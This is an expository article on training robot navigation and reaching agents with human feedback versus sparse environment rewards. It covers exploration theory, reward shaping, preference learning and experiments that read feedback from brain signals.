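# Human feedback versus sparse environment rewards for training agents on long navigation and reaching tasks

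## The two learning signals and the tasks on which they are compared

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The task's designer assigns this reward as a number, such as 100 points for reaching a goal or -100 for hitting a wall. For many tasks, the easiest reward to specify changes only when the agent succeeds or fails outright. But an agent that starts with random movements may never reach the goal, and so have no success to learn from. One remedy is for a person to judge, correct or steer the agent while it practises. Studies usually compare such an agent with one that learns only from the environment's reward. Common test tasks are navigation, in which a robot travels to a place, and reaching, in which a robot arm moves its hand to a point.

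### One robot and one goal

In *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals* (Akinola, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a simulated wheeled robot has to cross an 11 by 12 metre area with obstacles to reach a blue pillar. At each step the agent receives the state, which here is a list of 13 numbers: ten laser distance readings across the half-circle in front of the robot, the distance and direction of the pillar, and the robot's heading. It then picks one of three actions: move 0.3 metres forward, turn 30 degrees left, or turn 30 degrees right. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and learning means changing that rule. An attempt, or episode, ends when the robot reaches the pillar, collides with something, or has taken 120 steps.

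The agent does not chase the largest next reward. It tries to maximise the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives an example of how discounting favors shorter routes. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a goal reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to collect it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. With $\gamma = 0$, the agent would ignore any reward beyond its next step.

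### Sparse and dense rewards

In the pillar task, the environment pays +100 for reaching the goal, −100 for a collision and −1 for any other step. Without discounting, a robot that arrives on its 18th step scores 17 × (−1) + 100 = 83, and one that wanders until time runs out scores −120. The −1 is the same whichever way the robot turns, so it gives the robot no information about direction until it hits something or arrives. Such a reward is called sparse because it carries information only at rare events. Other experiments use slightly different numbers. For example, *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) gave a four-legged robot 10 for the goal, −10 for a collision and 0 otherwise.

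A dense reward is designed by hand to provide information at every step. Akinola and colleagues, who call it a "rich" reward, added two penalties to the sparse reward, one for distance from the pillar and one for facing away from it. The distance penalty is 8.0 at 8 metres and falls to 7.7 after one step straight towards the pillar, so better and worse actions receive different rewards after a single step. With this reward, the robot learned the task without any human help.

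Dense rewards take skill to design, though, and can mislead the agent. In *Maximizing BCI Human Feedback using Active Learning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2020) rewarded a simulated robot arm for closeness to its target. Every run failed because the arm moved greedily toward the target and never got around the obstacle. Adding extra reward to speed up learning is called reward shaping. Certain additions have been proven to leave the best policy unchanged, but a distance penalty chosen by hand is not necessarily one of them.

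### How long is "long"?

The horizon is the number of decisions between the start of an attempt and the goal. The best route to the pillar takes 17 to 19 steps. The arm in the reaching task of Wang and colleagues needs 33 to 41, and they describe their method as one for "long-horizon tasks". Elsewhere in reinforcement learning, that phrase can mean thousands of decisions, as in mining a diamond in the video game Minecraft. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a goal reward keeps about 67% of its value over 40 steps but only about two billionths of it over 2,000. A learner that succeeds over 40 steps would need at least a different discount factor for 2,000, so its success is weak evidence that it could handle the longer task.

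The horizon also depends on how much movement the designer assigns to each decision. If the wheeled robot moved 3 centimetres per decision instead of 30, the same drive would take roughly ten times as many decisions. The four-legged robot of Schiavi and colleagues has to cover 5 to 15 metres, but the agent chooses only a direction of travel, and a separate controller moves the legs.

Tasks also differ in how much changes from one attempt to the next. In Akinola and colleagues' task, the pillar never moves, and the robot always starts inside a square 20 centimetres wide. They fixed the goal because they thought a movable one would be too hard to learn from the 1,000 human judgements available. Other agents must navigate buildings they have never seen. In *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, a working group on navigation research (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) asked researchers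 to report exactly how much experience of the test environment an agent has had, because the amount in published work ranged from none to weeks.

### What a person can contribute

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and sorts human input by intention. People evaluate, instruct or describe, and sometimes they give information unintentionally, through a facial expression or a brain response to a mistake. Five forms of human input recur in navigation and reaching tasks.

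| Form | What the person does | What the agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative feedback | Watches an action and marks it good or bad, or gives it a number | A verdict on that action, with no hint of a better one |
| Preference feedback | Picks the better of two states or stretches of behaviour | An ordering of the two, both of which may be poor |
| Relative feedback | Gives the direction in which an action should change, such as "more to the left" | A direction, but not the size of the change |
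| Intervention | Takes over control for some steps when things go wrong | Better actions in the very states where the agent was failing |
| Demonstration | Performs the task, by remote control or by guiding the arm by hand | A whole sequence of good actions |

The last column can be roughly quantified in bits. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that a choice between two options carries at most one bit, the information in one clean yes-or-no answer, and that a demonstration carries much more. If exactly one of the wheeled robot's three actions is right in a given state and the agent has no idea which, the agent needs $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits to identify it. A demonstrated action supplies all of them. A verdict of "good" does too, but two times in three the verdict will be "bad", which leaves two candidates,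 so a verdict supplies 0.92 bits on average.

Noise greatly reduces the information in each verdict. A good-or-bad verdict that is right 60% of the time carries at most 0.03 bits if it is equally likely to be wrong about good and bad actions, so a thousand such verdicts carry less information than thirty error-free ones. Akinola and colleagues typically got about 60% accuracy when they read verdicts from brain signals.

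Experiments roughly agree with this ordering. In the navigation task of Schiavi and colleagues, 50 to 100 demonstration labels were enough for the agent to start learning. Relative feedback took 350 to 500 labels, and good-or-bad feedback took almost ten times as many as that. Programs supplied the labels, so the comparison gives little evidence about human error or fatigue. The ordering did not hold in a simulated billiards game, where relative feedback did as well as demonstrations or slightly better. Schiavi and colleagues suspect that demonstrations did so well in navigation because "head for the goal" is a good strategy there and takes only a few examples to learn.

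There is also a theoretical argument against any fixed ranking of demonstrations and comparisons. A person giving a demonstration may choose one of many safe, middling behaviours that reveal little about what they value, whereas a comparison between two extremes removes those options. In the model of *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), comparisons always beat demonstrations if such safe options exist and the robot already knows which aspect of behaviour to ask about.

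Human feedback also takes a person's time and effort. Schiavi and colleagues collected 500 relative labels by hand in under 40 minutes, less than five seconds each, by choosing between "already optimal", "clockwise" and "counterclockwise". Demonstrations require equipment and skill. Bıyık and colleagues note that robot arms with many joints are often too difficult to operate by hand, and that people do not always demonstrate the behavior they want. For example, there is evidence that drivers prefer an autonomous car to be more timid than they are.

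Interventions are harder to classify because one takeover can yield several kinds of information. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a correction as a change that turns a stretch of behaviour into a better one. The person's actions can therefore serve as a short demonstration, or the original and corrected behaviour can serve as a preference pair. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) takes the second approach. If a person could have stepped in and didn't, that may also be evidence that the agent was doing acceptably.

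### Three ways into the learning process

A learning algorithm can use the same form of human input in different ways. In *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) distinguish four places where the input can enter: the reward function, the policy, the exploration process and the value function, which estimates future return. In *A Survey on Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in Complex Environments*, Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi (2024) separate human feedback used as a policy, as a reward and as demonstrations. For a comparison with sparse rewards, the useful distinction is between input used as a reward, as a guide to exploration and as actions to imitate.

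The simplest way to use human feedback is to have a person watch the wheeled robot and say "good" or "bad" after each move. Each "good" counts as +1 and each "bad" as −1, and the agent maximises the total, either in place of the environment's reward or in addition to it. If the feedback replaces that reward entirely, the agent's goal is to win the person's approval, and any consistent mistake the person makes becomes part of that goal. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi add that feedback always arrives late and may refer to the last action or to the last ten. Akinola and colleagues decided against this scheme because the person would have had to pay attention throughout training.

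They used the verdicts to guide exploration instead, influencing which actions the agent tries before it knows their results. They first trained a small neural network on about 1,000 verdicts to predict which action the person would approve of. Following its predictions gives a crude policy that moves the robot roughly towards the pillar. This policy controls the robot in about 80% of episodes at the start of reinforcement learning, and its share falls steadily to zero by the halfway point. The sparse reward defines success throughout, so the human input only has to bring the robot to the pillar often enough for the learner to receive the +100. The learner can then improve beyond the crude policy.

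Imitation trains the policy to reproduce the person's actions, which it treats as correct. It needs no reward, but a policy trained only by imitation has no way to outperform its teacher. Robot systems that rely on takeovers often combine imitation with reinforcement learning. *OHP-RL* (2026) criticises earlier systems for weakening the person's corrections by combining the two, and instead uses takeovers as a reference signal that directly shapes the policy updates.

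It is common to combine the two signals. Wang and colleagues let a policy learned from human feedback control the agent for the first 20% of training. They also had the agent copy its own past actions whenever those had led to a higher return than it expected. They gave agents trained without human feedback the same copying method, so that they could separate the effect of the feedback from that of the copying.

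Comparisons between human feedback and sparse reward can test quite different things. If human judgments replace the reward, the two agents pursue different objectives and can only be compared by some outside measure. If the judgments guide exploration, both agents learn from the same sparse reward but only one receives feedback, so the experiment measures how much the feedback helps, not whether it could replace the reward. Experiments that use imitation often lack a comparison with imitation alone, which might have solved the task without any reward.

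### The algorithms underneath

Four learning algorithms recur. Q-learning estimates the return that would follow each action in each state, and picks the action with the highest estimate. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) extends this to continuous actions, such as a steering angle, by training a policy that outputs one exact action and a second network that scores it. Soft actor-critic (SAC) also trains a policy and a scoring network, but its policy outputs probabilities, and training adds a bonus for varied choices. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy's probabilities directly from the agent's latest attempts and keeps each adjustment small.

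Q-learning, DDPG and SAC are off-policy, so they can learn from actions chosen by a person or by another policy. This makes it easy to mix in human data and allows hindsight relabelling, which treats a state the agent reached as if it had been the goal. PPO is on-policy and is designed to learn from data generated by the policy it is improving. Akinola and colleagues nevertheless used it successfully with guided episodes mixed in during the first half of training.

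### Keeping score

Success rate is the share of test episodes in which the agent reaches the goal, but definitions of reaching it differ. Anderson and colleagues recommend that the agent stop within two body widths of the goal and signal that it is done, so that arriving by chance doesn't count. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) gives 3 metres as the typical threshold for robots that follow spoken or written directions. In the pillar task, the episode ends automatically once the robot comes within half a metre. This is more lenient than Anderson and colleagues recommend, because the robot never has to recognise that it has arrived.

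Success rate ignores detours. Anderson and colleagues therefore proposed success weighted by path length, or SPL. A failed episode scores 0, and a successful one scores

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{\ell}{p}\right)$$

where $\ell$ is the length of the shortest path to the goal and $p$ is the length of the path the agent took. SPL is the average score over all test episodes. Take four episodes with a shortest path of 5 metres. The robot arrives after 5 metres, after 6.25 metres and after 10 metres, and in the last episode it crashes. The scores are 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0, so SPL is 2.3 / 4 = 0.575, while the success rate is 75%.

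Agents that behave very differently can have the same SPL. An agent that fails half the time and otherwise takes the shortest path scores 0.5, and so does one that always arrives by a route twice as long as necessary. SPL also measures distance rather than time, a weakness that *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) addresses. This matters for a robot whose three actions include two turns on the spot, because when path length is measured in metres, the robot could spin for fifty steps before setting off without lowering its score.

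## Theory: why sparse rewards stall learning and what a teacher adds

When rewards are sparse, the time an agent takes to reach the goal by chance depends partly on the distance to the goal, but often more on what happens after a wrong move.

### Random search in a lock and in a room

Consider a combination lock with three buttons and a dial that has to advance 18 places. At each place, one button moves the dial forward and the other two send it back to the start. An attempt lasts 18 presses, so every press has to be right. These numbers roughly match the pillar task of Akinola and colleagues, where the robot has three actions and the best route takes 17 to 19 steps. An agent that presses at random opens the lock with probability

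$$\left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^{18} = \frac{1}{387{,}420{,}489}$$

The agent needs about 387 million attempts on average, or 7 billion presses, and one more place on the dial would triple both. It doesn't improve before its first success, because every failed attempt earns the same reward.

A better learning algorithm barely helps an agent that gets no sign of progress before the reward. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, prove that for any learning algorithm there is some task with $A$ actions and $T$ steps per episode where the algorithm needs at least $T(\lceil A^T/2 \rceil - 1)$ steps of experience to have an even chance of solving it. For three actions and 18-step episodes, that is about 3.5 billion steps. The proof uses a task in which exactly one sequence of actions earns a reward, so the agent may have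 to try almost all of them.

In most rooms, a robot can reach a pillar by many routes, and a wrong turn sets it back a few steps instead of ending the attempt. Whitehead (1991) analysed tasks like this by tracking only the agent's distance from the goal, which turns the search into a random walk along a line. Suppose the goal is 18 steps away and no place is more than 40 steps from it. If a random move is as likely to help as to hurt, the walk takes about 1,100 steps on average. If 55% of moves lead away from the goal, it takes about 160,000, and the time grows exponentially with the size of the space. Whitehead thought that many interesting tasks have this outward drift. For example, someone assembling an engine by fitting parts together at random will undo progress more often than make it.

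According to Liu and Brunskill (2018), in *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient*, random search is good enough if each move from one state to another has an equally likely move back. The time needed to try everything then grows polynomially, as a fixed power of the number of states. Most grid worlds, where an agent moves between the squares of a map, meet this condition. Locks and games with trapdoors, such as the difficult Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, do not. The pillar task meets it only in part, because a left turn undoes a right turn but a collision ends the attempt.

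### Systematic search

An agent that can see the dial does not need to search at random. It can record which buttons it has tried at each place and always head for an untried one. There are 18 × 3 = 54 combinations of place and button, and each attempt can test at least one new combination, so 54 attempts, or 972 presses, are enough.

This holds quite generally. When actions have predictable results, Laidlaw and colleagues cite a bound of $S \times A \times T$ steps for R-MAX, a directed method, where $S$ is the number of states. When results are partly random, the best known guarantees are still polynomial. UCBVI-BF, which adds a bonus to the estimated value of rarely tried actions, needs on the order of $T^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ samples to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best return.

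Even plain Q-learning can search systematically. Whitehead proved his exponential result for a learner whose estimates all start at zero and that receives zero reward everywhere except at the goal. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a simple change to the task representation or the starting estimates makes the problem tractable. Their later paper, *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, describes one such change, which is to penalize the agent for every action, as the pillar task does with its −1 per step. The penalty makes actions the agent has tried look worse than those it hasn't, so it tries new ones.

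But these guarantees require a small number of states. Suppose we divide the 11 by 12 metre area of the pillar task into squares as wide as one forward step and allow 12 headings. That gives about 17,600 states, and with three actions and 120 steps per attempt, the R-MAX bound is about 6 million steps, which is feasible in simulation but not on a physical robot. The robot also observes 13 numbers rather than its square, and if each could take only ten values, there would be $10^{13}$ states. Novelty bonuses, which reward a neural-network agent for visiting unfamiliar states, are meant to keep the benefit of directed search without a table of every state.

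### The effective horizon

PPO and most other popular algorithms explore largely at random, yet they solve many tasks that the worst-case bound puts far out of reach. To explain this, Laidlaw and colleagues start from a very simple algorithm. For each step of the task in turn, it tries every sequence of $k$ actions, finishes each attempt at random $m$ times and averages the returns. It then commits to the first action of the best sequence. The total cost is

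$$T^2 A^k m = T^2 A^{\,k + \log_A m}$$

steps. The effective horizon is the smallest value of $k + \log_A m$ that gives the algorithm at least an even chance of finding the best policy. It takes the place that $T$ has in the worst-case formula.

In the lock, random play after a right press almost never ends in success, so $m$ has to be enormous and the effective horizon is about as long as the real one. If every right press before the first mistake earned a point, a few random attempts would be enough to tell a right press from a wrong one, and the effective horizon would barely depend on the length of the lock. It would stay just as short if the agent received all those points at the end of the attempt, because a right first press would still raise the average final score by at least a point. This shows that the lock is hard because its final reward is all or nothing, and that delay alone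 doesn't make a task hard.

To test the measure, Laidlaw and colleagues built a collection of 155 game and grid-world tasks small enough for a program to list every state. In 104 of them, the action that scores best when followed by random play is also the optimal action. PPO found an optimal policy within 5 million steps in 80 of those 104 tasks, but in only 15 of the other 51. Across the tasks PPO solved, the bound based on the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number of steps PPO needed, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case bound. In the first 50 steps of the Atari game *Freeway*, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. PPO solved this task in under 1.5 million steps, whereas the worst case would have been more than $10^{25}$.

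For a robot arm, the measure is more useful as a way of thinking about the task than as a number to calculate. It covers only tasks with predictable results and a fixed set of actions, and computing it requires a complete table of the task. It also ignores generalisation, in which the agent applies what it learned in one state to similar states.

A teacher can give the algorithm a guide to follow when finishing its attempts, in place of random actions. If the guide picks the right button 60% of the time, the lock opens about once in 9,800 attempts instead of once in 387 million. At 80%, it opens about once in 56. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this idea on 82 tasks in which PPO started from an existing policy, trained on human data or on a similar task, and report that the effective horizon accurately predicted the change in training time. Their results for reward shaping are weaker. Across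 77 versions of grid worlds with reshaped rewards, predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for deep Q-learning. An older measure did better for deep Q-learning, with a correlation of 0.70.

### How many labels a noisy teacher must give

Suppose a person answers the question "was this button right at this place?" $n$ times. Each answer is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the agent goes with the majority. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, limits the risk of error:

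$$P(\text{majority wrong}) \le e^{-2n(p - 1/2)^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{2(p - 1/2)^2}$$

which is about 150 labels at 60% accuracy and 37 at 70%. The bound is cautious, and an exact calculation gives about 65 and 15. Either way, the cost depends on the square of the teacher's margin over guessing, so a modest gain in accuracy saves most of the labels.

The lock poses 54 such questions, which makes 8,100 labels at 60% accuracy. But if each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, two or three of the 54 probably will be. Being 95% sure of all of them at once takes about 350 labels each, or 18,900 in total. In general the number is

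$$\frac{SA \ln(SA/\delta)}{2(p - 1/2)^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of any mistake. This grows roughly in line with the number of states. A lock twice as long needs a little over twice as many labels, whereas random search needs the square of 387 million attempts.

No one could label every state of a realistic task. The grid version of the pillar task has 52,800 state-action pairs, which would need nearly 8 million labels at 150 per pair. Akinola and colleagues had about 1,000 labels with an accuracy of about 60%, enough to settle six or seven pairs. The robot could use them only because a neural network also applied each label to similar states. If the network distinguished just three situations, with the pillar to the left, ahead or to the right, there would be nine pairs to settle, which would take 1,350 labels. That is close to the number they had, and the resulting policy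 would head roughly towards the pillar, as theirs did.

Generalisation can also extend a label to states where it is wrong. *FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) uses good-or-bad labels to train agents on Atari games. It guards against this error by training several networks on different samples of the labels. Where the networks disagree, the agent ignores them.

A teacher can also be accurate but rarely available. Whitehead analysed a critic that is always right but comments on only a fraction $P$ of steps. The agent stores these verdicts separately from its estimates of environment reward and adds the two when it picks an action. The expected search time is at most $kSA/P$, where $k$ is the greatest distance from the goal. Commenting on one step in ten instead of every step therefore raises the bound tenfold but leaves it linear in the number of states. Whitehead noted a practical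 problem: a verdict arrives after the agent has left the state where it applies. If the agent can undo bad moves, or restart as soon as it hears "bad", the search time depends only on the length of the solution, not on the size of the space.

The label counts assume independent errors. If a person misunderstands the task and gives the same wrong answer every time, a thousand labels are no better than one. A simulated teacher that flips its answers at random never makes this kind of mistake, so it is much easier to learn from than a person who is right just as often.

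### When extra reward changes the goal

The most direct way to use these verdicts is to add them to the reward. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) warns that an arbitrary addition can change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. Whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, add

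$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to its reward. The theorem is that every policy that is optimal with the added reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa.

The proof takes only a few lines. Consider an attempt that passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$. The discounted sum of all the additions is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

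because the potential of every state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. Set the potential to zero wherever an attempt can end, and only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent's choices have no effect on where it starts, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. The argument works equally well from any later state. For tasks that never end, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the last term shrinks to nothing as long as $\gamma < 1$ and the potential is bounded.

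*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) stresses the condition on end states, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the potential in the pillar task is minus the distance to the pillar in metres, and rewards are not discounted. A robot that starts 8 metres away and crashes 1 metre from the pillar would receive a total shaping bonus of 7, while one that crashes immediately would receive almost nothing. If the potential is set to zero at every end state, both would receive 8, the same as a robot that starts at that distance and reaches the pillar.

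The dense reward of Akinola and colleagues penalizes the robot at every step for its distance from the goal. It is not potential-based, because a potential-based reward would depend on the change in distance. Ng and colleagues also proved that if we know nothing else about the task, potential-based rewards are the only additions based on single moves that are guaranteed to be safe. Other additions may still work well. Xiao and colleagues add a point whenever the agent takes the action that their networks confidently predict a person would approve of, which is not potential-based either. In the Atari game *Bowling*, their agent scored about 180, compared with a human expert's 150.

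A good potential reduces how far ahead the agent has to look. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the theorem, points out that the ideal potential is the best return achievable from each state. With that potential, the best action has an average shaped reward of exactly zero and every other action has a negative one, so the agent only has to look one step ahead. Knowing those returns would mean having already solved the task, so in practice the designer supplies a rough guess, such as the estimated number of steps left.

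People don't naturally give feedback in the form of potentials. Suppose a person's verdicts are the robot's only reward, and the person gives +1 for each step towards the pillar but just −0.2 for a step away, perhaps to avoid discouraging it. A robot that drives straight there in 18 steps collects 18. One that moves back and forth for the full 120 steps collects

$$60 \times (1 - 0.2) = 48$$

so it learns not to arrive. If the penalty for retreat is $c$, moving back and forth pays better whenever $60(1 - c) > 18$, that is, whenever $c$ is below 0.7. With a penalty of exactly 1, each loop earns zero, just as it would with an undiscounted potential that rises by 1 per step.

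Keeping the environment's reward helps in this case. With −1 per step and +100 at the pillar, arriving totals 83 + 18 = 101 and moving back and forth totals −120 + 48 = −72. But even with a large goal reward, moving back and forth can score higher if the attempt can go on long enough. In Klassen's example, the agent loses 1 per step, the goal gives 100 and the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward and a step back then give 2 − 1 = 1, and repeating them eventually gives more than the goal does. Klassen quotes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

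### Feedback that only guides the search

*Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) observes that reward both defines which behaviour is best and helps the agent find it. The paper's method, HuGE, uses human feedback only to help the agent find that behaviour, as does the method of Akinola and colleagues. If a person praises progress too generously, the robot might go round in circles for a while, but it gets no reward for circling and so has no reason to continue once it finds something better.

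Wrong advice still slows learning. Suppose a guide recommends the right button at every step of the lock except one, where it always recommends a wrong button. An agent that follows it strictly never succeeds. If the agent instead presses at random 10% of the time, it opens the lock about once in 97 attempts, compared with about once in 3.5 with the same random presses and a guide that makes no mistakes. Torne and colleagues allow for such errors by choosing at random which states to explore from, with promising states more likely to be chosen. They argue that bad feedback, or none, slows exploration but doesn't stop the learner from converging to the best solution. That guarantee applies only in the long run. Without a usable guide, the lock again takes hundreds of millions of attempts, which is more than a robot can make.

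This approach therefore needs an environment reward, or some other test of success, that identifies the goal correctly. HuGE replaces the reward with hindsight relabelling, but someone still has to specify the goal state. The agent also has to reach the goal often enough before the guidance ends, which happens halfway through training in Akinola and colleagues' experiment. An agent that had not succeeded by then would have to search without help again. The environment's reward also has to lead the agent to a better route than the guide's. The −1 per step does this because it makes a 17-step route worth more than a 40-step one. With a reward of 1 at the goal, 0 elsewhere and no discounting, the agent would have no reason to prefer the shorter route.

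### Praise relative to the current policy

People also judge the same action differently depending on how the agent behaved before, so the meaning of their feedback changes as the agent improves. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online participants to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing a forbidden area. In the first two rounds, participants saw either a bad dog that cut straight through the area, an alright dog that took a detour or a good dog that took the best legal route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. On a scale from −50 (criticism) to 50 (praise), participants gave the dog's first step in that round an average of 9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good.

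MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback as the advantage of an action, which is how much better it is than what the agent would do on average:

$$A^\pi(s, a) = Q^\pi(s, a) - V^\pi(s)$$

The advantage of an action is $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, where $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy $\pi$, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from following $\pi$ from the start. Suppose three actions lead to returns of 0, 5 and 10. If the agent nearly always picks the worst, the middle action has an advantage of about +5 and deserves praise. Once the agent nearly always picks the best, the middle action has an advantage of about −5. The best action's own advantage falls from about 10 to about 0 as the agent learns to pick it, which fits the observation that trainers give less feedback as learning goes on.

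An algorithm that treats feedback as a fixed reward can misread this fading praise. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this with TAMER, a method that Knox and Stone tested with human trainers. MacGlashan's team used many rapid rewards to teach a wheeled robot to stay still near a ball. When they then gave it one more reward for staying, it drove off, because the single reward was smaller than the earlier bursts and lowered the estimated value of staying below that of moving forward.

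Their own algorithm, COACH, changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ directly, in proportion to the feedback $f$:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha f \, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

The gradient points towards making the action more likely, $\alpha$ sets the size of the change, and dividing by the action's probability corrects for how often the agent tries it. Praise makes an action more likely and criticism makes it less likely. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, this update is a standard policy-gradient step, and the policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change improves. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves a similar result for a version that applies each piece of feedback to several recent actions. Advantage feedback also removes the incentive to go in circles. The advantages of an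 agent's actions average zero under its own policy, so an agent that habitually circles receives zero feedback on average for continuing.

Real feedback only partly fits the model. When the alright dog took its usual detour, the advantage was zero, but participants gave it −18.3. That was harsher than the score the good dog got for doing worse than before, though the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. People seem to have judged the dog partly against its past behavior and partly against the best route, and COACH's guarantee doesn't cover feedback that mixes the two.

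### Are preferences harder to learn from than rewards?

A comparison between two attempts contains less information than a score for each. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that this need not make learning much harder. They place an interface between the person and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The interface keeps a set of every reward function that fits the person's answers so far. When the algorithm needs a reward for a new attempt, the interface checks whether the functions in the set give roughly the same value. If so, it returns that value. Otherwise, the person compares the new attempt with a fixed reference attempt several times, and the interface converts the share of comparisons the new attempt wins into a reward.

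The agent then needs no more practice than it would with a true reward, though this doesn't count the person's work. In problems small enough to list every state and action in a table, the number of comparisons the person makes grows with $(SA)^2$, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. It doesn't depend on how much practice the algorithm needs. Methods that modify the learning algorithm itself can need fewer comparisons.

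This result doesn't mean that preferences solve the exploration problem, because Wang, Liu and Jin leave exploration to the underlying algorithm and use the person's answers in place of whatever reward the person has in mind. If the person cares only whether the lock opens, any two failed attempts are equally good and comparing them teaches the agent nothing. But if they prefer the attempt that got further, the comparisons are as useful as a dense reward.

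The theory also needs people to be inconsistent in a predictable way. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers attempt 1 to attempt 2 with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of the two attempts. Close calls then produce mixed answers, and the mix reveals the size of the gap. A person who always chose the better attempt would reveal only the order. Suppose one route always earns 5 and another earns 10 or 0, depending on luck. Knowing that 10 beats 5 and 5 beats 0 isn't enough to decide between them if the lucky outcome has a 40% chance. Wang, Liu and Jin prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify in such cases, and also when the formula linking rewards to choices is unknown.

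Large gaps in reward cause a related problem. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an attempt with a reward advantage of 10 is preferred 99.995% of the time and one with an advantage of 11 is preferred 99.998% of the time, so telling the two apart takes hundreds of thousands of comparisons. Telling an advantage of 0 from an advantage of 1 takes only a few dozen, since the rates are 50% and 73%. In many earlier papers, the number of comparisons needed for the guarantee therefore grows exponentially with the range of the reward. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) traces this to comparing each new attempt with a weak reference, which almost always loses, and avoids it by choosing the pairs differently. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) also removes the exponential term, but its guarantee improves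 more slowly as comparisons accumulate. Both papers are about language models, but their results suggest asking people to compare robot attempts of similar quality.

In some tasks, an agent provably needs exponentially more attempts to learn when a teacher scores only the whole attempt than when the teacher scores each step. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study agents that receive a single score at the end of each attempt. They give an algorithm that learns from such scores, or from comparisons between attempts, with a number of samples that grows polynomially with the horizon, provided that one fixed mix of situations roughly covers everything the agent's possible policies might encounter. But they also construct a two-step task whose reward depends on $d$ unknown numbers. An agent that sees the reward for each step needs on the order of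 $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts, while an agent that sees only the total needs a number exponential in $d$.

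## Experiments that read feedback from brain signals

When people see a mistake, their brains produce an involuntary response that electrodes on the scalp can detect. Several research groups have used this response to label a robot's actions as good or bad, so the person only has to watch. Two studies from Columbia University, by Akinola and colleagues in 2019 and Wang and colleagues in 2020, compare agents trained with and without this feedback. The comparison is unusually direct because, within each study, both kinds of agent use the same learning algorithm and sparse reward.

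### Detecting an error response

An error-related potential, or ErrP, is the brain's response to an error. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (Xu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a dip in the voltage at the scalp that follows errors people see, hear or feel, which makes it usable in many tasks. People produce ErrPs when they make a mistake, when they learn that they did badly, when a machine misreads their command and when they watch someone else make a mistake. Robot training relies on ErrPs from people watching the robot, and Akinola and colleagues cite evidence that these are comparatively hard to decode. Published accuracies range from just above chance to 80%.

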